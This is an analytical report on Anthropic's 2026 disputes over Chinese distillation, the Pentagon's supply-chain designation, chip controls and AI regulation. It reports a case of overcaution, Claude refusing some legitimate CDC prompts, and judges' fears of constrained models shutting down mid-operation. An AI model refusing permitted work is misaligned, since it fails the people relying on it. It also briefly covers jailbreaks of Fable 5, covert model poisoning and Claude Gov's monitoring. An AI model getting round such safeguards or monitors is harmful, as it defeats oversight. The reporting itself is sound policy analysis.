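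The number of exchanges does not show how much the copied answers contributed to the Chinese models. To measure that, someone would have to train the same model without them and compare the two, and only the Chinese companies have the means to do so. The public evidence that large-scale extraction took place is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it explains most of China's progress.

It is also unclear what the government can do about distillation. Anthropic's Sarah Heck asked Congress to respond with export controls on American computing power. Existing controls do not cover distillation itself, according to *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Kevin Wolf, who formerly ran export administration at the Commerce Department, said in late June that "querying it through an API is not exporting the model." The department was still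 restricting Fable 5 on the opposite theory at the time. The September advisory suggested that developers secretly give suspected distillers slightly altered answers. The Next Web pointed out that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing it.

### Anthropic's case for chip controls

Chinese models have improved rapidly despite the chip controls Amodei supports, and some critics cite this as proof that the controls have failed. Anthropic replied in February that this progress depended "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models, and that extracting them on such a scale also requires advanced chips. In its view, these critics give Chinese engineering too much credit.

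That reply could make the policy hard to test, because the controls would appear to work if Chinese models fell behind, and copying could be blamed if they caught up. The argument also depends on how much distillation contributed. If Lambert is right that Moonshot's own work matters most, clever engineering can make up for a lot of missing hardware, and the controls will delay Chinese labs less than Amodei expects.

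The steps Chinese companies take to get chips are better evidence. Kratsios said Moonshot had used Nvidia's GB300 servers, possibly by way of Thailand. Overseas data centres had let Chinese developers use Nvidia chips without importing them, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Its unnamed sources said that if Moonshot lost that access entirely, it expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more. A shortage that could delay a model by months is a real constraint, even if engineers can work around part of it.

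The government has since restricted overseas access with a rule that took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). On 3 December, Congress was still considering stricter chip controls in the annual defence bill, The Washington Sun reported in *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026). The November rule is closer to what Amodei asked for than anything the government has done about distillation or open weights.

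Nvidia has the opposite interest, since every restriction on chip sales takes away potential customers. David Sacks also favours exports, and told Axios that the danger lay in "bureaucratic controls fueled by hysteria, fear, and companies seeking regulatory capture". Supporters of exports want other countries to build on American technology. Mowshowitz thinks that selling China the hardware for a better model is a self-defeating response to a strong Chinese one. The two sides disagree partly about whether the United States gains more when China depends on American chips or when it is short of them.

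### What Anthropic stood to gain

Open models put pressure on Anthropic's prices. Fortune reported that Fable 5 cost $50 per million tokens of output, compared with $15 for K3, $4.40 for GLM-5.2 and $0.87 for DeepSeek V4. Prices per token can mislead because some models use many more tokens than others for the same job. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that Fable 5 also cost more per task in tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, at $2.75 compared with $0.95 for K3.

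This pressure mattered more because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors wanted to know whether it could keep charging so much. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, told Osmonbekov that the Alibaba affair might make Anthropic look strategically important, but he expected doubts about its future profits to weigh more. In October the analyst Patience (2026) argued in *Patience on AI* that open-weight models "don't need to win market share to set the price", since customers can use them to negotiate. He reported that investors were discussing a valuation of $1.4 trillion to $1.5 trillion. At that valuation, even a small change in expected profits is worth billions of dollars to shareholders.

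Anthropic's revenue nevertheless reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter, 45% more than in the second, and Axios found that business customers were still paying its premium prices. Anthropic also faced cheaper competition from OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol cost $1.04 per task in the same tests, almost as little as K3. A crackdown on China would not have removed that competition.

Some of Anthropic's choices are hard to explain by profit alone. In a February statement on the dispute with the Pentagon, Amodei said the company had given up "several hundred million dollars in revenue" by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. He also opposed a ban on American companies' use of Chinese models, though a ban would have protected Anthropic more directly than anything he proposed. His opposition is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the industry had already come out against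 a ban and he had little to gain from supporting one.

He also told senators in 2023 that releasing large open models was dangerous, well over a year before DeepSeek showed that a Chinese open model could threaten American companies. Anthropic was already selling a closed model when he said this. Its detailed complaints about distillation date from 2026, when the Chinese threat was plain, and they fit its commercial interest better than the rest of its case does.

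### Pirated books and copied answers

Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit over pirated books, and critics told Axios that this made it an awkward critic of distillation. Masnick called the complaint about distillation "rich", because every leading developer had trained its models on whatever material it could find. He doesn't think either practice is theft. In his view, training a model on books amounts to reading, and training it on another model's answers is much the same.

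The comparison is fairly close. In 2025 a federal judge, William Alsup, ruled that training on copyrighted books was fair use but that building a library from pirated copies was not. So Anthropic's legal trouble was over how it got the books. Its best complaint against the Chinese companies is also about how they got the answers, through false accounts and in breach of its terms. Anyone who thinks the false accounts were wrong should think the same of the pirated library, and Anthropic can hardly object to learning from other people's work as such.

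But Anthropic having once done something similar doesn't make the Chinese companies' conduct any better, even if it makes Anthropic hypocritical. A financial motive doesn't make a claim false either. Nearly everyone in this dispute has one, including people who contradict one another, and they can't all be wrong. Amodei's claim that China needs American chips to overtake the United States should be judged on the evidence, whatever it does for Anthropic's share price. So should Nvidia's claim that defenders benefit from open models, although Nvidia profits when more people run them.

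Anthropic's commercial interest matters more for its count of 28.8 million exchanges than for Amodei's reasoning about computing power, because anyone can examine the reasoning but only Anthropic can see the records behind the count. Anthropic also gains if senators believe the number. The reports from OpenAI and Google and the September advisory make it more credible that the campaigns took place, but they do not confirm Anthropic's exact figures or its view that the copying accounts for a significant part of China's progress.

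## The Pentagon dispute over military use of Claude

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon put its business at risk, unlike its complaints about Chinese developers, which suited its commercial interests. In early 2026 the company refused to drop two restrictions on military use of Claude, and it estimated that the government's response could cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

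American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, apparently with few complaints. Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Military users had their own models, called Claude Gov, and a looser usage policy than ordinary customers. They could use Claude for offensive cyber operations and to analyse foreign intelligence, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

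That autumn the two sides began discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) defended each restriction differently. He objected to fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement, mainly on practical grounds. He wrote that they "may prove critical for our national defense" but that current models were too unreliable to power them, and he had offered to help the Pentagon with reliability research. Better models and proper oversight could therefore remove this objection.

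Amodei's objection to mass domestic surveillance would only grow stronger as models improved. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. Each record reveals little by itself, but Amodei warned that powerful AI could automatically combine them into a detailed picture of every American's life. He thought this was legal only because the law had not caught up with AI. He supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence.

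### Who decides what the military may do

On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every Pentagon contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February. Anthropic's Sarah Heck gave an account of the meeting that the government did not dispute. She said Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department.

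He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires. Amodei called the threats contradictory, because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it. Amodei refused on 26 February.

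The Pentagon had a serious argument against letting suppliers add their own prohibitions. Congress and the courts decide what the armed forces may lawfully do, and elected leaders answer for how they do it. If every supplier could add prohibitions, an officer would have to check contract terms as well as the law. People can also disagree about what counts as "mass surveillance". Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, accused Anthropic of seeking an "operational veto". He said its leaders told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its restrictions. A commander in the middle of an operation might not have time to call.

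Anthropic replied that it understood that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that it had never objected to a particular operation. Michael disputed this, citing an unnamed Anthropic executive who had questioned the use of Claude in one operation while talking to a software vendor. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use. He had also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. At a hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer said the government could simply choose not to buy a model that didn't meet its needs (Bloomberg Law, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026).

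A company that refuses to sell its product for some use does not veto that use if the buyer can go elsewhere, and Hegseth said he could. The Pentagon's argument would be much stronger if every frontier developer imposed the same two restrictions, because a few companies would then decide what the military could do with the best AI. The argument is also stronger on surveillance than on weapons. A manufacturer is well placed to judge that its product is too unreliable for weapons, but on surveillance Amodei was using a contract to fill what he saw as a gap in the law, and the Pentagon could fairly answer that this was a job for Congress.

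### What the designation forbids

On 27 February, after Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, Hegseth announced on X that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have barred a firm that sold boots to the army from using Claude to answer customers' emails. The government later conceded in court that no statute allowed such a ban.

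The formal designation, dated 3 March, was narrower. It rested on two laws, which Anthropic (2026) distinguished in a brief to the appeals court in Washington:

- Section 3252 of the military code lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or for commanding forces.
- Section 4713 of the public contracts code, part of a 2018 law on supply chain security, was the basis for excluding Claude from the department's information systems, including when contractors supplied it.

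In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) told customers that the designation covered Claude only when they used it directly in Pentagon contracts. A company that supplies boots to the army, for example, could therefore keep using Claude for its emails. The Pentagon gave its own offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

No American company had received this designation before, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). Section 3252 concerns the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert a system. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the threat as foreign intelligence, terrorists or "other hostile elements". Anthropic had stated its terms openly and offered to leave, which a saboteur would not normally do.

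In a four-page memo of 2 March, Michael argued for treating Anthropic as one. He wrote that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the department would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party". Anthropic gave the court evidence that it could do neither, and the government did not rebut that evidence. Once Claude is on a military system, Anthropic cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new model before they use it.

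The government then changed its argument, saying the real danger was that Anthropic might secretly poison a future version of Claude. This is harder to rule out, since tests can miss a hidden flaw. But the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings its users cannot inspect, so the only difference left was whether officials trusted the company.

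The military did not immediately stop using Claude after the designation. The Next Web reported that Palantir's Maven targeting system ran on Claude during the war on Iran, which began on 28 February.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* covers the case in Washington, and Lin's order describes the one in California.

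| Date (2026) | Court | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Both | Anthropic sues |
| 26 March | Northern District of California | Lin temporarily blocks Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the section 3252 designation |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Three judges refuse to suspend the section 4713 designation but agree to hear the case quickly |
| 27 August | Northern District of California | Lin rules for Anthropic on nearly all its claims |
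| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | The three judges uphold the section 4713 designation, 2–1 |
| 13 October | D.C. Circuit | Anthropic asks for a rehearing, including by the full court |

The D.C. Circuit based its April refusal on the harm that could occur while the case continued. MeriTalk quotes the judges as weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering in how the military obtains AI during a war.

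In August, Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had not given the company a chance to respond first. Some of her best evidence came from Michael, whose memo called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Officials also discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos that spring. Lin thought this was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage.

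Lin also found that the designation broke the Pentagon's own rules. The rules require the under secretary for intelligence to provide a risk assessment, but Michael had written it while negotiating with the company. Section 3252 also requires considering milder measures, and the record contained no evidence that Hegseth had done so. She stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

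A month later, however, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" to stop it from doing work the department considered authorised, according to Huamani. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the majority also rejected the retaliation claim and took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

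A model trained to refuse certain requests can fail in this way even if its developer takes no further action. Something similar happened in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The episode is a good reason to test a model before relying on it in combat, but weak evidence that the developer might sabotage it.

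The two rulings are partly compatible because they concern different laws. Lin read section 3252 as aimed at covert acts by an adversary. Anthropic complained in its rehearing petition that the appeals court had let the secretary exclude a contractor under section 4713 without "any evidence of hostility or bad motive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Frazier argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) that the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling and that Congress had different threats in mind. However, the courts disagreed about retaliation in the same dispute.

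As a result, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic from Trump's ban across the rest of the government and from Hegseth's order to contractors. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), the government was likely to appeal against her decision. On 20 November, Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full D.C. Circuit would probably rehear the other case, because it had reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018. By early December, there was no sign of a decision on the petition.

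### What OpenAI and other rivals did

Within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to provide the Pentagon with AI. Hegseth's January memo required the "any lawful use" wording in every AI contract, so OpenAI presumably accepted the term that Anthropic had refused. OpenAI and the Pentagon reportedly also agreed on a "safety layer". In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed this as "safety theater" and said that much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon were saying about it was "just straight up lies". He was attacking a competitor that had just replaced his company, and his memo does not show how much protection the safety layer gave.

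A group of OpenAI and Google employees filed briefs supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit in March and April. They did so in their personal capacities, and neither company filed its own brief there. In the California case, 38 people working at major AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage experts from discussing AI's dangers.

Four technology trade associations also backed Anthropic in Washington. One of them was the Computer and Communications Industry Association, whose *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) later criticised the September ruling for increasing uncertainty for contractors. Anthropic's other supporters included 149 former judges, former heads of the armed services, the American Civil Liberties Union and the libertarian Cato Institute. Rozenshtein, the law professor who found the legal basis for the June order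 plausible, filed a brief for Anthropic in this case. A fellow at the America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief for the government. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reported that in October Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, joined those asking for a rehearing.

Anthropic was therefore the only leading developer to lose its Pentagon business over these terms, but it was not the only one that thought the government had gone too far. It had far more public support in this dispute than it had over the open-weights letter in July. People could support Anthropic without agreeing with it about surveillance or weapons, because even a contractor with no view on either could worry about what the Pentagon might do to a supplier that argued with it.

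### Control of Claude in February and June

In both disputes the government objected to how Anthropic controlled a closed model. In February the Pentagon thought Anthropic had too much control over what customers did with Claude, while in June officials thought it had too little, because users could get past Fable 5's safeguards. These complaints are compatible, since the Pentagon was worried about limits on its own use and the Commerce Department about use by foreigners. Both departments relied on laws written mainly to address foreign threats, and both acted before Anthropic had a formal chance to respond.

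Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms only because Claude is closed. If Anthropic had published the weights, the military could have run the model without its agreement, and a licence forbidding surveillance would have been hard to enforce. The Pentagon depended on a supplier, which is the risk the open-weights signatories had warned about. A government that doesn't want any supplier to have a veto has a good reason to prefer open models.

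Anthropic had less control over Claude Gov than over Fable 5. In June it defended Fable 5 by pointing to its ability to monitor users and stop attacks. Its defence in the Pentagon case was that it could do neither on military systems. Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the software that produces them cannot intervene. The company has to rely on the contract and on how it trained the model. Both defences were true of the deployments they described, but they show that keeping weights private does not by itself let a developer see or stop misuse.

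### Did the Pentagon dispute influence the June order?

News reports linked the two disputes from the start. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban*, described the June order as a major escalation of a showdown that had begun with the talks over military use. He gave no evidence that one dispute had caused the other. The Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release* reported that relations had seemed to be improving. Anthropic's account in the Californian case of a "productive and constructive" meeting with senior White House officials on 17 April supports this. The newspaper also wrongly reported that the Pentagon clash had ended in a negotiated resolution. Anthropic was still challenging the designation in the D.C. Circuit when the June order arrived.

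The Pentagon also remained angry after Commerce withdrew that order. More than three weeks later, on 24 July, Michael said that "there is no AI company more hostile to the warfighter", Axios reported. Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks, according to Amodei, and it had accepted nearly every military use. Michael had negotiated with the company and written the case against it, so his remark is better evidence of the Pentagon's mood than of Anthropic's conduct.

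Lin's finding of retaliation makes it more reasonable to suspect the same motive behind the June order, since it concerns the same administration and company a few months earlier. But her ruling covers only the actions of February and March, and the D.C. Circuit's majority saw no retaliation in the designation it reviewed. The June order also came from a different department, and the White House denies any connection. No document or named official has shown that the Pentagon dispute helped cause the order.

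## Safety testing, regulation and Anthropic's allies

While Anthropic was suing the government over the supply chain risk designation, it was asking Congress to give officials more power over AI companies. On 10 June, two days before the order that took Fable 5 offline, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a regulator that could keep dangerous models off the market.

### A regulator modelled on aviation

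Amodei took the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as his model because AI, like an aircraft, is useful but can kill many people if badly designed. Until then Anthropic had mostly asked for transparency laws that require developers to disclose their safety procedures and test results and to report serious incidents. Amodei wrote that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew enough about the dangers to write good detailed rules. The hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview convinced him that it was time for binding rules.

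Anthropic (2026) published the details alongside his essay as its *Advanced AI Framework*. The rules would apply to a company that trains models with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The company would have to test its models for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could worsen the other three. It would publish a summary of the results with each significantly more capable model, and an overall risk assessment at least every six months. An evaluator with no financial interest in the company would review that assessment and publish any disagreements. The government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random to stop companies from choosing the most lenient.

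Anthropic was less definite about enforcement and offered legislators several options. An agency might act if a company skipped the required work, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little access, or if the company or evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe even with the model's safeguards on. The agency could then seek fines, stop the company from releasing more models or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

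Anthropic's framework is looser than aviation regulation because it lets a company launch a model without prior approval, whereas the FAA must certify a new type of aircraft before an airline can carry passengers in it. Amodei came closer to the FAA's system in his July post, where he asked for tests before release.

The framework also leaves a gap, because a start-up that earned and spent too little could publish a dangerous open-weights model without being covered. In July Amodei wanted tests for "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed", which would need a different threshold. Anthropic had suggested that legislators might later add one based on capability.

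SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block ‘dangerous’* (2026) called Amodei's proposal far more aggressive than most people's. OpenAI published its own plan for federal rules eight days before Anthropic did. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* finds that the two plans differ sharply on enforcement, because the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block a release. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggests that the AI industry and the administration could soon agree on a body like FINRA, the industry-run organization that supervises American stockbrokers. Anthropic therefore has more support for outside scrutiny of frontier models than for giving the government the power to stop them.

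### State laws and election money

Anthropic gave qualified support to California's SB 1047 in 2024. Since then, according to Amodei, it has helped pass transparency laws in California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315). It wants Congress to override such laws only if federal rules are at least as strict as the strongest measures in Anthropic's framework, and only on the subjects those rules cover.

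Anthropic's main political opponent is Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections) that favours light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. It launched in August 2025 with around $100 million, and by February it planned to spend $125 million in 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm signed the open-weights letter, gave it $25 million each, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its largest donors.

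Anthropic supports the other side through Public First Action, a nonprofit connected to three super PACs, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). The company gave it $20 million in February and another $20 million on 21 July. Anthropic (2026) says neither gift can be used to influence an election. News outlets had reported the first gift as money for candidates, and neither the company nor the nonprofit had disclosed the restriction before Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* revealed it in April.

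The restriction probably matters less than it seems, because if Anthropic pays for a nonprofit's public education work, the nonprofit can spend more of its other donors' money on elections. Public First Action had plenty of other money. It had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (Axios, 2026). Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money to a super PAC that supports AI regulation, as *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported on 16 July. Super PACs can spend such gifts on elections.

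The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result did not give Leading the Future an obvious ally.

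Leading the Future's largest bet on a competitive general election race was $4.8 million for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost in November. Counts of total spending vary. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) puts it at $27.9 million by the industry's super PACs and $44.4 million by those favouring safety rules or opposing the industry on populist grounds. The larger figure includes groups with no known link to Anthropic. The money's effect is hard to judge, since most Republicans backed by either network lost in a good year for Democrats. Hiscott and Hendrycks, who work at the Center for AI Safety, welcomed the results but thought it unclear how much AI had affected the races for Congress (*AISN #85*, 2026).

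### The order of 2 June and the August framework

Before Trump signed his executive order on AI security, some officials described the coming system as an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines. Tech Policy Press points out that the final text forbids this by ruling out mandatory licences. An earlier draft gave the government 90 days to review a model, but Trump rejected it because he feared it would stifle innovation, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). The signed version allows up to 30 days.

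According to the White House's text of the order, a developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, using classified tests of the model's hacking abilities. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The developer and the government then choose those partners together, so that organisations such as hospitals and utilities can strengthen their defences before the general release.

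The developer can decline at any point. The Brennan Center concluded that if the 30 days ran out while the two sides still disagreed, the developer could apparently release the model anyway, though it would know that the government might retaliate. The centre also doubted that the agencies could do the work. One of the three in charge, the cybersecurity agency CISA, had lost a third of its staff.

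Officials finished the framework in August and kept it secret. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reviewed a draft and suggested edits in late July, according to *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (Gioino, 2026). Companies can submit only closed models. The framework also does not let officials use it against open models after their release, Axios reported. Because the text is not public, some details of the government's scheme in this table come from the June order.

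| | The government's framework | What Anthropic asked for in June and July |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Voluntary | Mandatory |
| Models | Closed | Open and closed, above a threshold |
| Dangers tested | Hacking | Hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research |
| Who tests | Government agencies | The developer, with an independent evaluator |
| What the public sees | Nothing, since the tests are classified | Summaries of results and the evaluator's review |
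| If a model fails | The developer may still release it, unless officials use another law | An agency can seek fines or a ban |

The administration has not publicly explained why it left out open models. One practical reason is that the best ones are Chinese, and Moonshot has little reason to volunteer its models to the NSA. That does not explain the exemption for American developers, some of whom were willing to talk. According to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026), Nvidia and Meta attended the meeting on 4 August, and the exemption was probably meant to keep the United States competitive with China. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that officials seemed more afraid of "a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition.

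The exemption is backwards as a safety policy because nobody can recall published weights, so a test before release is worth more for an open model than for a closed one. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, objected instead that a voluntary process for closed models alone "concentrates the uncertainty" on a few companies, one of which is Anthropic.

### Can Anthropic object to the June order?

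A company can support a government power and still object to how officials use it, as an aircraft maker might want the FAA to be able to ground unsafe planes but contest the grounding of its own. But a company that fights regulation whenever it applies does not meaningfully support it. Anthropic's framework offers a way to check whether the company's support is meaningful, because it was published before the order. The White House says it had already threatened export controls by then, so Anthropic may have written the framework's safeguards with such a dispute in mind.

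Under the strictest version of Anthropic's proposal, officials would have needed a finding, from the company or an independent evaluator, that Fable 5 posed a significant risk of catastrophe with its safeguards working. They could not have acted on their own assessment of the risk or directly on Amazon's report. Once they had the finding, they would have had to ask a court for a remedy. If the danger was imminent, they could have imposed a temporary remedy, which would have lapsed unless the court upheld it.

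The agency would also have had to hold models "of equivalent capabilities" to the same standard. That would have forced officials to explain why GPT-5.5 could stay on sale when it found the same flaws. Their answer was that the model underneath Fable 5 was more powerful than its rivals, and Anthropic's wording would have let them argue that to a judge.

A "transparent, fair, clear" process might therefore still have taken Fable 5 offline for a few days. The main difference is that Anthropic would have received the evidence in writing and had somewhere to challenge it. Officials would also have had a remedy that suited the problem. The June order, as an export control, excluded only foreigners, but a jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal.

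The framework is weaker on jailbreaks discovered after a launch. Companies would have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", which Anthropic defines to include stolen weights, catastrophic harm and certain kinds of deception by a model. A jailbreak that harmed nobody would not count, so Anthropic would not have had to report Amazon's finding. In the settlement that ended the June order, the company promised to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks, which goes further than the law it had proposed three weeks earlier.

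Anthropic's objection to the order is valid by the standards of its own proposal, but that proposal gives developers considerable protection. Anthropic allowed legislators to "mix and match" the safeguards, and an agency bound by fewer of them could have ordered a recall directly. The company has not said whether it would accept a recall it disagreed with under a version with fewer safeguards.

Many others shared Anthropic's complaint about procedure. In August, five Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand asked the administration what standards it used to judge a model dangerous, which agencies decided and what recourse companies had. Rasser wanted a process set out in statute, and the Brennan Center thought only Congress could create an independent testing authority.

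### Did Anthropic's warnings invite the order?

The security researcher Peter Girnus blamed the order on how Anthropic had described its product. Two days before the order, Amodei had written that Mythos Preview proved "beyond doubt" that AI models were tools of strategic consequence, and that frontier models threatened the financial system and national security. Officials who believed him had reason to take a breach of Fable 5's safeguards seriously.

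The warnings changed policy. The administration took office promising to remove rules on AI, and Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, counts Anthropic's disclosure of Mythos and the dispute over military use among the reasons it changed course. A presidential memorandum of 6 June banned unlawful AI surveillance of Americans but also let the government drop suppliers whose conduct repeatedly conflicted with its policy. Klare does not blame Anthropic for any of this. Amodei had wanted the government to become more involved, and he welcomed the order of 2 June as an incremental step.

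Girnus is probably right that Anthropic made an intervention more likely, but that does not mean Anthropic should have kept quiet. If Mythos was as good at hacking as the company thought, officials needed to know, and they could have learned about the jailbreak from Amazon anyway. The criticism is strongest when applied to the afternoon of 12 June. Anthropic had told the government for months how dangerous its technology was, and then asked officials to accept within hours that this breach was minor.

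### Where Anthropic had company

In late July Axios described Anthropic as isolated in nearly every major policy fight, but noted an exception, the petition *Pacing the Frontier*. It was published on 28 July with 1,134 signatories, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Willison counted 1,324 five days later. The signatories included Amodei, his co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

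The signatories feared that AI systems would soon do much of the research needed to build better ones, while competition kept every company from slowing down. According to Fortune (2026), they wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to control the pace, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, stresses that they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They signed as individuals, so the petition does not commit OpenAI or Google to anything.

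It is still good evidence that Anthropic's central worry is common among people who build these systems. OpenAI's Sam Altman said the next day that he had discussed the "need" to slow development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead sponsors of what they called the three strongest state AI safety laws went further and urged the companies to immediately agree on a pace among themselves.

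After the June order, Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a way to rate jailbreaks. All three later signed the open-weights letter. Amazon had reported the jailbreak that led to the shutdown, and it had as much reason as Anthropic to want an agreed way to judge the next one. A shared scale is easier to agree on than a law because it helps every company that sells a closed model and gives no one the power to block a release.

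The closest cooperation came in December. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said they had promptly told the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They saw no immediate threat to the public, but supported the government's call for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, newer encryption that is designed to withstand quantum computers and does not have these weaknesses. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years early.

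*Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) called the joint statement rare. It followed a week of conflicting warnings that had unsettled financial markets, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). In June the government had learned from Amazon of a weakness in Anthropic's safeguards and acted within a day. This time the companies reported the weaknesses themselves, and officials worked with them on the public response.

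OpenAI and Anthropic had taken different sides over the open-weights letter, but they handled the cryptography flaws in the same way. Both restricted access to the research and will not publish their methods, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*. This gives banks and websites time to change their encryption. If either company had published the weights of the model that found the flaws, anyone with enough computing power could have started looking for them too.
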